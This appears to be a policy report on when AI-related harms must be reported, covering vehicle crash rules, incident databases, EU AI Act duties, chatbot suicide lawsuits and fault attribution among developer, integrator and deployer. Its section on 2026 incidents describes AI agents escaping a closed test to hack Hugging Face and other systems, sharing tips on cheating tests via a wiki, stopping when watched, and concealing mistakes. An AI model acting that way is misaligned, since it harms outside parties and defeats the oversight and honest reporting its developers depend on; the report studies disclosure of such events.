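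Causation still plays a small part. If the automated vehicle doesn't touch anyone or anything, the crash counts only if the vehicle contributed to it (for example, by braking suddenly) or someone alleges that it did. The rule for minor damage also contains a rough substitute for fault that doesn't require an investigation. The operator must report $500 of damage if its robotaxi bumps into a parked car, but normally doesn't have to if another car does the same damage by bumping into a stationary robotaxi.

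NHTSA issued the current version on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June. It lasts three years from the date of issue, so it will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA changes or renews it. Companies must now report severe crashes within five days, instead of the one day that Gailmard and colleagues describe. A crash is severe if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts as severe if a vehicle needs towing, and operators report less serious crashes monthly. For Level 2 systems, companies don't have to report less serious crashes. Companies that fail to report risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

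### Counting crashes without mileage

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files. The files described in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* run from 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026, and older reports are in a separate archive. A single crash can take up several rows. If a carmaker files one report and two updates, and a software supplier with different information files another report, that crash has four rows. Anyone counting crashes should keep only the latest version of each report and then merge those that share an incident number. Some duplicates will remain, because NHTSA can't always match reports when details such as the vehicle identification number are missing or wrong. NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts may exceed the number of crashes.

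Trends across the 2025 amendment are also unreliable. The amendment added the $1,000 damage threshold for less severe crashes and mostly ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash. These changes could reduce the number of reports even if the roads were no safer. In earlier years, companies also sometimes confused automated driving systems with Level 2 systems, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this.

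The largest gap probably comes from crashes that carmakers don't hear about. Robotaxis tend to record and transmit a lot of data. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some transmit little, so the manufacturer may learn of a crash late or never. If the owner doesn't mention that the system was on, nobody may be able to tell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One learns of 90 from its cars' data, and the other learns of 20 from customers. The first would appear to have 4.5 times as many crashes only because it detects more of them.

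A company doesn't have to seek further details, but it must update a severe-crash report if it receives important new ones. Outsiders have difficulty identifying late reports because the deadline starts when the company learns of the crash, and the public files give the dates in a report only by month and year.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would most want these fields when trying to work out what went wrong. NHTSA receives the full versions, so it can investigate crashes that can't be explained from the public files.

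The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so readers can't calculate crash rates from the public files alone. In another invented example, one operator reports 60 crashes and another reports 15. If the first fleet drove 30 million miles and the second drove 3 million, the second has the higher crash rate despite filing fewer reports, with 5 crashes per million miles compared with 2.

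NHTSA uses crash reports to choose which crashes to investigate, and one troubling case may be enough to prompt an investigation. Researchers can use the reports to study the circumstances of known crashes. They can also check whether a new software version accounts for a larger share of reports than of miles driven, if the operator discloses both. A fair comparison with human drivers would need crashes of the same severity, because many minor collisions between ordinary cars are never recorded in a database.

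### Databases built from the news

Most AI products are neither medical devices nor cars. Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that most jurisdictions lack legal mandates and systematic procedures for reporting AI incidents. Public databases partly fill this gap but differ in how strong a link to AI they require.

- The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". An allegation is enough, and so is a near miss.
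- The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Near misses don't count as incidents under that definition.
- The AI Harm Framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of the AI system. CSET uses it to classify incidents, and the AI Incident Database hosts the results.

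The TruDi lawsuits would easily pass the first test, since the patients allege harm and blame the AI. They would pass the OECD's test only if the allegation turned out to be true, or if whoever applied the test accepted it provisionally. They would not clearly pass CSET's test, because the public evidence doesn't link the injuries to anything the AI did. The faulty labels from Sonio Detect might enter the AI Incident Database as a near miss, but they would not count as an incident under the OECD's test.

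Nobody can say how many incidents in the whole AI Incident Database pass its own test but fail CSET's. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the classification systems the database hosts covers every entry. A count based on the classified entries would apply to the rest only if the two groups were similar.

The 429 device reports that Handley and colleagues reviewed give some idea of how large the difference could be. Of these, 256 would pass a test that accepted any report in which AI might have played a part. If the report itself had to contain some indication of this, 108 would pass, which is 148 fewer. Even those 108 only potentially involve AI, and fewer would show a direct link. The proportion could be quite different for the public databases, because news stories may contain more or less detail than device reports.

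The database's editors consider much of this uncertainty unavoidable. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and two of the database's classification systems. They found that reports often leave doubt about the cause, the extent of the harm or the technology involved, and they recommend designing records to allow for this. The database hosts a system for classifying technical causes that labels each entry "known" or "potential". Labelling doubtful cases seems better than excluding them, because researchers can apply a stricter test later but can't recover an incident that nobody recorded.

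Deciding what counts as one incident is also difficult. If the same chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 500 people, that could count as one incident or 500. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with harm from one model spread across many products. The decision can change a count far more than the causal test does, as Mengesha and colleagues found when they removed repeated stories from their search results on chatbots and self-harm.

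Whether an event enters these databases depends more on publicity than on causation. Another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, explicitly defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from anyone and runs a leaderboard to encourage contributors, so its coverage partly depends on what a small number of people choose to submit. Reporters would rarely cover a single missed tumour, but they can give headlines to a harmless mistake by a famous company's chatbot. Replacing "implicated" with a looser word would therefore add few missed tumours, because nobody has written about them.

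### The three records compared

| Record | What enters | What is missing | What mainly explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled medical devices (suspicion rule) | Deaths and serious injuries to which the device may have contributed, and malfunctions that could cause them; many are mechanical | Whether AI played a part, in about a third of the reports that Handley and colleagues reviewed; errors visible only across many patients; how often people use each device | Mostly the form, blank fields and case-by-case reporting; the threshold already admits suspicions |
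| Vehicle crashes (involvement rule) | Crashes above a set severity with the system engaged within 30 seconds, whatever the cause | Crashes the company never hears about; mileage; redacted details; minor Level 2 crashes | Mostly uneven vehicle data and the lack of a duty to report mileage; the severity limits explain the missing minor crashes |
| Public databases (mostly news coverage) | Events that someone publicly connects with AI; the strength of the link varies by database | Harms that attract no coverage; technical details; a consistent way to count repeated failures | Mostly publicity; the causal test matters when researchers classify or count the entries |

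## Disputed cases: agent incidents of 2026 and deaths after chatbot use

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI intruded on several outside websites and systems. Nobody seriously disputes the company's role in the two best-known incidents, but in one of them any harm is hard to identify. When people have died after long conversations with a chatbot, the harm is obvious, but families and companies disagree about the cause.

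### Hugging Face and the German wiki

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model left a closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. No human seems to have told them to. The models accessed a limited amount of private data, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

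In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other online services, and it brought in outside researchers to study the models' behaviour. OpenAI needed only days to establish that its models had broken in, which is all that a reporting duty would require it to know, but much longer to work out why.

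The other incident began earlier but became public later. For about two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone can edit, to share tips on cheating in the company's tests. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, and other accounts give up to 18,000. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

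The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The researchers suspect staff knew even earlier, because the agents stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the wiki.

### Harm, cause and a model on the market

Either incident is reportable under the AI Act only if it involved a listed harm, the model is linked to that harm, and the Act covers the model. The link is the easiest of these to establish, because OpenAI has confirmed that its agents carried out both incidents, and neither would have happened without them.

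It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face case involved a qualifying harm. Nobody died or was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack. They note that the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does list serious cybersecurity breaches. The OECD incident monitor's AI-written entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the event as an incident because the malfunction "directly led to" a cyberattack.

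The wiki incident fits none of these categories well. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. The moderators had to delete pages, and one agent responded by pointing the others to a backup page. This was a nuisance for the people who run the site, but far less than serious harm to property.

OpenAI would not have had to report the wiki incident under any causal threshold, even an involvement rule, because there was no listed harm. Once OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done, the incident would have met the causal requirement of even a much stricter rule, one that required an established cause. To cover the incident, a law would have to list a different type of event, such as a developer losing control of its agents, which Gomez and colleagues want to make reportable whether or not anyone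 is harmed.

The most contested point is whether the Act covers the models at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because it came from an unreleased model in an internal test. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, disagrees, pointing out that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product, available in Europe. OpenAI says that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible.

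MLex (2026) reports that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be closed. It would be odd if a developer had to report harm from a planned test on real systems but not from an accidental one.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *Lawfare* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but warn that future ones may not be. The facts support this warning, because the attack involved a marketed model as well as an unreleased one. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the best argument for a duty to report would not have applied, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion.

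| | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Listed harm | Doubtful under the Act; probably a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | None shown |
| Causal link | Clear | Clear |
| Model on the EU market | One of the two | Not disclosed |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI five days later | Outside researchers, months afterwards |
| Report to the EU's AI Office | Yes | Accounts conflict |

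### What the Commission received and asked for

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but accounts differ on whether it also reported the wiki. TNW and Nolan write that the Commission confirmed in early September that it had received a report on the wiki, without saying when it had arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the wiki. Both versions seem to be based on comments by a Commission spokesperson, who said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Some journalists may have mistaken a statement about the Hugging Face report for one about the wiki.

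The causal threshold could make a difference in a third incident, the main subject of Euractiv's coverage. Outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. It filed no formal report. A company that can't confirm an attack doesn't have to report it under a rule that requires an established or probable link. If the rule requires only suspicion, credible outside evidence could be enough to require a report, provided the alleged attack was serious enough.

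In October, with these questions still unsettled, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to the November account that Uuk summarises, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission can ask all of this without first showing that any single incident was serious under Article 3(49), so its investigative powers partly substitute for a wider trigger, but only for incidents it has heard of.

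American law is no more helpful. Arnold and Llerena examine the "critical safety incidents" in California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois define identically in laws that take effect in 2027. Only one type, a model's deception of its developer, requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face attack might count as deception outside such a test. The risk condition is harder to meet, and the developer would often need a full investigation to know whether it was met. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce that information, so a law shouldn't demand it before a report is due. They would base the duty to report on whether an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failure of safety or security. The wiki would probably qualify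 on the first and last grounds.

### OpenAI's own rule

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. According to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the wiki as a research finding and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. TNW notes that OpenAI had already signed one standard, the EU Code, but accepts that the Code has no obvious place for an episode like this.

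OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework doesn't require an incident to have caused harm. The company commits to publishing unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and says it favours openness even when it isn't sure how much an incident matters. This removes most of the causal question, because OpenAI has to establish that its model did something, which it can usually do from its logs, but doesn't have to trace the effects on anyone else.

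Under the procedure Fried and Sabin describe, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally ones that involve third parties, take longer. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though legal and security obligations can delay the details.

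OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. In some, models concealed mistakes or invented missing data, and in others they uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. None of the six would clearly have been reportable under the AI Act or SB 53, so the framework records failures that the laws miss. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest happened in October, while OpenAI says it observed all six in the last six months. If both are right, at least one case went unnoticed for more than four months.

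The wiki belonged to a third party, so a similar case would probably go on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline. That is a weakness in a framework OpenAI promised because of the wiki. In another incident, one of OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. The framework allows early notice in such a case but doesn't require it.

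The main objection is that OpenAI decides what qualifies. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal only to senior leadership. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should expand existing laws so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

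Outsiders also find it hard to check a company's explanation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

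### Anthropic's disclosures

The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that Anthropic began a large review of its own records within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These resemble what drug safety calls solicited reports, because the company went looking for them. They also suggest that one company's disclosure can lead others to find and report their own incidents, which no causal threshold would do.

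Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives two causes for the four incidents. Someone had misconfigured the tests, so models that were told they were in a simulation were connected to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and continued recklessly. Anthropic classed the models' behaviour as misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

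Both causes pass the but-for test, since either a correct configuration or a more cautious model would have prevented the break-ins. What a company reports could therefore depend on which cause it finds first. An engineer who finds the configuration error first might record a staff mistake and stop there, much as a hospital might record a missed tumour as the doctor's error. Anthropic also examined the models' behaviour, and other developers can learn most from that part of its investigation.

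Anthropic's response was more prompt and informative than OpenAI's handling of the wiki, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic assessed its own product. The AI Office sent questions to both companies.

### Deaths after conversations with a chatbot

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. The Raines blame deliberate design choices that kept him talking.

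In its answer that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said the chatbot's responses had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. It also argued that he had broken the terms of use, and that misuse or unforeseeable use had caused or contributed to the harm. No court had yet ruled on the cause, and the Raines had asked for a jury trial.

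Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still make things worse with its other replies. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out the chatbot as a cause, since a bad reply may be enough to lead a person already at high risk to suicide. Under the but-for test, the chatbot was a cause if Adam would not have died when he did had it answered differently. California juries usually decide whether a product was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, but a product normally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened anyway.

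OpenAI's argument about misuse would matter under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which excludes harm due to unexpected misuse. But OpenAI can hardly call it unexpected that distressed people confide in a chatbot, since it publishes estimates of how many do. Alongside its October 2025 figure for suicidal conversations, the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 of the 800 million it had at the time, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure shows what caused the users' distress.

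Mental-health crises that people survive raise the same dispute. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three concern people who say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions or a severe breakdown. Because the plaintiffs in those three cases survived, they can describe what they believed and when. But early signs of mania include talking a lot about grand ideas at odd hours, so long conversations with ChatGPT could be a symptom of the illness as well as a cause.

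Many such cases will never produce a finding on causation. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, which ends the case without deciding what caused the death.

The table shows how each trigger would apply to a death like Adam Raine's, assuming the law covers the chatbot and the company knows about the death.

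| Trigger | What the company would need to find | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement: any use in the week before the death | The user's account and the date of the last conversation | Yes, along with a vast number of coincidental deaths |
| Narrow involvement: the user had discussed suicide with the chatbot | The same, and a search of the conversations | Yes |
| Suspicion | Replies that could have contributed | Yes, if the replies were as the complaint describes |
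| Code of Practice: "suspect with reasonable likelihood" | Replies that make a causal role reasonably likely | Arguable; it depends on how the company reads its own logs |
| More likely than not | The user would probably have lived if the replies had been different | No, on OpenAI's account |
| Established cause | A verdict or an independent investigation | Not before a trial, and perhaps never after a settlement |

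The narrow involvement rule looks like the best of these for a first report. It depends on a fact that the company can check, leaves out most coincidental deaths and doesn't require the company to admit fault. It would still cover many people whom the chatbot didn't harm, including some to whom it offered help. It would miss people who never mentioned suicide but whose delusions the chatbot encouraged, so a law would need a separate condition for those cases.

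### What a single case can establish

A full set of conversations shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, and in what order. It can reveal a fault in the product even if the cause of death remains in dispute. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Engineers can test for this by simulating many long conversations and counting the bad replies, and they can fix it without waiting for a jury's verdict. Several reports with the same pattern would help engineers decide where to look.

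The conversations can't show how the person would have fared with different replies or with no chatbot. A handful of cases also can't show whether the product raises the overall risk of suicide, because many suicides would occur among its users even if it had no effect. Comparing versions with different safeguards would require linking conversations to death records while protecting people's privacy.

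At present, chat records are rarely connected to evidence that the user has died. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations by looking through his phone after his death. OpenAI had stored the same conversations, but in the company's records, a user who has died looks much like one who has stopped using the product.

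## Attributing harm among model developer, integrator and deployer

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model it runs on, so one company holds the conversations, the settings and the model. Other products involve a separate model developer, integrator and deployer, each with only part of the evidence. Each can also have honest reasons to think that another caused the harm, or that another will report it.

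Suppose that a hospital doctor asks an AI assistant to check a new prescription. The patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the doctor wants to add co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. The assistant gives no warning. A week later the patient has a serious bleed, which he survives. In this invented case, three things had gone wrong:

- The developer's model doesn't recognise the interaction. Engineers later ask it the same question without any other instructions, and it nearly always makes the same mistake.
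- The integrator had instructed the model to mention only a short list of very dangerous combinations, because doctors complained about constant alerts. This combination wasn't on the list.
- The hospital had switched off the interaction check in its separate pharmacy software, because staff thought the assistant had made it redundant.

Either of the first two faults was enough to prevent the assistant from warning about the drug interaction. The pharmacy check would have caught the interaction if it had been turned on.

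### What each party sees

At first, nobody knows all three facts.

| Party | What it can see | What it could honestly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The patient's file, the doctor's account, the assistant's answer and its own pharmacy settings | The doctor made a prescribing error, or the product is faulty and its maker will report it |
| Integrator | Its own instructions and logs, but not the bleed until someone mentions it | The model made a medical mistake, and the hospital removed the safeguard that should have caught it |
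| Model developer | At most one request and one reply among millions, with no sign of an injury | The integrator decided which warnings to show, and whoever sells the medical product will report it |

All of these conclusions are partly true. The hospital's first conclusion is the most damaging, because if the hospital records a prescribing error and stops there, the integrator and developer never hear of the case. The integrator's instructions also hide the model's mistake, because the developer can't tell from this one reply whether its model missed the interaction or left it out as instructed.

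### Who has to report in the EU

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device. The integrator, as manufacturer, would therefore report the bleed under the device rules once a causal link was reasonably possible, and the AI Act would require no separate report of the injury. The example continues as if this exemption didn't exist, to show how the AI Act divides the duties for products outside medicine.

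The provider has the main duty to report, and a customer can become the provider under Article 25. A hospital does so if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If this hospital had bought a general writing assistant and told doctors to check prescriptions with it, the hospital would have to file the report, perhaps without realising it. The original supplier would still have to help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In the case described here, the integrator remains the provider because it sold the assistant for checking prescriptions, and switching off a separate pharmacy program didn't modify the AI system.

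Article 25 also requires the integrator and the model developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't specifically mention incidents, so a sensible integrator would negotiate access to the developer's logs before one occurs.

Under Article 26(5), a hospital that has "identified" a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting duties, according to the European Commission's draft guidance. Recording a prescribing error does not amount to identifying a serious incident. The same paragraph also requires the hospital, whether or not anyone has been injured, to inform the provider and the authority and stop using the assistant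 if it has reason to think that the assistant presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Both articles are among the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postpones.

The model developer has no duty under Article 73, because it isn't the provider of the finished system. If its model is classed as having systemic risk, it must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it has to learn about them first. Under Measure 9.1 of the Code of Practice, signatories review police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases. They also help integrators, users and others report to them or to the AI Office, by informing these parties of direct reporting channels "if available". The Code can't oblige the integrator to use such a channel. If nobody tells the developer that its model was involved, its 15-day reporting period may never start.

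If one company had made both the model and the assistant, its AI Act reports would mostly go to the AI Office, which could compare them with what it already knows about the model. With two companies, the integrator reports to a national authority and the developer to the AI Office, so one patient's injury may be recorded in two separate files. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so someone could connect the files if the model is identified in both.

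### When either of two faults would have sufficed

The model missed the interaction, and the integrator's instructions would have kept the warning off the screen anyway. Neither fault passes the but-for test by itself, because the other would still have prevented the warning from appearing. The hospital's decision to switch off the pharmacy program does pass, but that program isn't part of the AI system, so switching it off isn't a malfunction of that system. Each organisation could therefore give a truthful reason for reporting nothing.

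The simplest solution is to apply the test to the finished product. The assistant gave no warning, and the doctor would probably have chosen another antibiotic if it had. The Act's definition supports this approach because it refers to a malfunction of an AI *system*. The integrator then has to report even if it does not yet know whether the error came from the model or from its own instructions. This approach helps less under the Code of Practice, where the question is whether the *model's* involvement led to the harm. A developer could argue that the integrator's instructions made the model's error irrelevant.

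Computer scientists have also tried to repair the test itself. One attempt is the Halpern–Pearl account, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews with legal causation in mind. To apply it, an analyst first lists the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. In the hospital case, the bleed happens if the pharmacy check is off and either the model misses the interaction or the instructions suppress the warning.

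A fault is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions. First, the fault and the harm both happened. Second, the harm would depend on the fault under some contingency, meaning a change to other facts, and that change must not create a link that wasn't there. Third, the cause includes nothing superfluous. For the model's error, the contingency is that the integrator had allowed every warning. A correct model would then have prevented the bleed and the faulty one would not, so the error is a cause. The instructions are also a cause by the same reasoning, with a correct model as the contingency.

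Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a fault's degree of responsibility for a harm as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on the fault. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes have to change before the result depends on any single vote, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, no other votes have to change, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

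| Fault | Facts that must change first | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital switched off the pharmacy check | None | 0 | 1 |
| The model missed the interaction | The integrator's instructions | 1 | 1/2 |
| The integrator's instructions suppressed the warning | The model's error | 1 | 1/2 |

The degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares of the blame. A company's degree can also change even if its behaviour doesn't. If the hospital had set the assistant's screen to hide all warnings, any one of three faults would have been enough to keep the warning from the doctor. The degrees for the model's error and the integrator's instructions would then each fall to 1/3.

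The result also depends on how finely the analyst describes the events. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children who throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock shatters it, and the second would have done so if the first child hadn't thrown. Once the analyst includes which rock hit the bottle, the first throw has a degree of 1/2 and the second a degree of 0. In the hospital case, the model never produced a warning, so the instructions had nothing to suppress. An analyst who includes that detail would give the model's error a degree of 1/2 and the instructions 0. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) presents a stricter version of the account, which would treat the two faults in the simpler description as a single joint cause.

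Halpern accepts that there isn't always one right description, and thinks people should argue about which is better. That seems reasonable in court, but a company with 15 days to decide whether to report could choose the description that clears it.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected given what they knew. Suppose the integrator believed that 90% of hospitals kept their pharmacy check on, and that the model would have given the warning if the integrator had not removed it. For a patient with this interaction, the integrator's degree of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If the hospital believed that the assistant caught 95% of interactions, the hospital's degree of blame is 0.05. Both numbers are low because the integrator and the hospital each relied on a safeguard that the other had removed.

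### Why a report doesn't need a share

A regulator deciding whether to investigate needs to know that the assistant gave no warning and that the patient bled. Working out each party's responsibility takes evidence from all three organisations. Nobody has all of that evidence at the start, and the report is partly meant to bring it together.

A threshold based on responsibility would also be perverse, because it could exempt companies when more had gone wrong. If the law exempted any company whose degree was below 1/2, both companies would have to report in the original case, but neither would in the version where the hospital also hid the warnings. The degrees are also little help with prevention. If the developer repaired its model but nobody changed the instructions, the next patient would be in just as much danger.

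### Experiments on tracing faults

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can find the faulty step when several AI agents work on a task together. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. The experts looked for the earliest decisive error, meaning one whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

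Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step 14.2%. However, when the researchers added up the results for one system, all their methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors.

Accuracy has risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps how each step used earlier ones, then traces how suspicious steps affected the result. It identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the exact step in 52.7%. On runs into which researchers had inserted an error, those figures were 85.4% and 80.3%. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) found the step in 55.2% of failures from automatically generated systems, but in only 29.3% of those from a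 hand-built system, whose logs are longer. Such scores need some caution, because *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound, meaning a method can do well partly by guessing where errors usually occur.

An agent may also just repeat a mistake it received. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks at each handover whether an agent used its information faithfully. In one run, a program correctly identified two towns and the next agent misread one of them. The method beat a single reading of the whole log by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points. In the hospital case, an investigator would similarly ask whether the model saw the full list of medicines and missed the interaction, or whether the integrator's software left warfarin off the list.

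A more basic difficulty is that experts disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) asked three specialists to mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps anyone marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and only one specialist marked 56.1%. The paper concludes that many failures have several defensible explanations, and that earlier tests were wrong to count all but one as mistakes.

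Annotators agreed more in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where they had complete records and had to choose one step. But they followed a different rule from Zhang's experts. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and didn't, they blamed that component. In the hospital case, Zhang's rule would probably select the integrator's instructions, if those came first, while Chen's would point towards the missing pharmacy check. People who agree on every fact could therefore name different organisations.

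Chen and colleagues also measured how missing records affect attribution. With each component's inputs and outputs, their standard method found the right component in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. The hospital has little more than outputs. With both inputs and outputs, re-running the system to test possible explanations raised the step figure from 30% to 33%. None of these experiments divided the log among separate companies, which would probably make attribution even harder.

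### The records that investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as an unclear request or a broken tool; and "cognitive" errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. It then lists the records that would let an investigator check each one.

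| Record | Who would probably hold it | What it could settle in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: instructions, questions, reasoning and replies | Integrator, and the developer if it stores requests | Whether the model considered the interaction before leaving it out |
| System documentation: exact version, settings and recent changes | Integrator and developer | Whether engineers can reproduce the error, and whether an update introduced it |
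| Tool information: versions, data returned and errors | Integrator and hospital | Whether the assistant received the full list of medicines |

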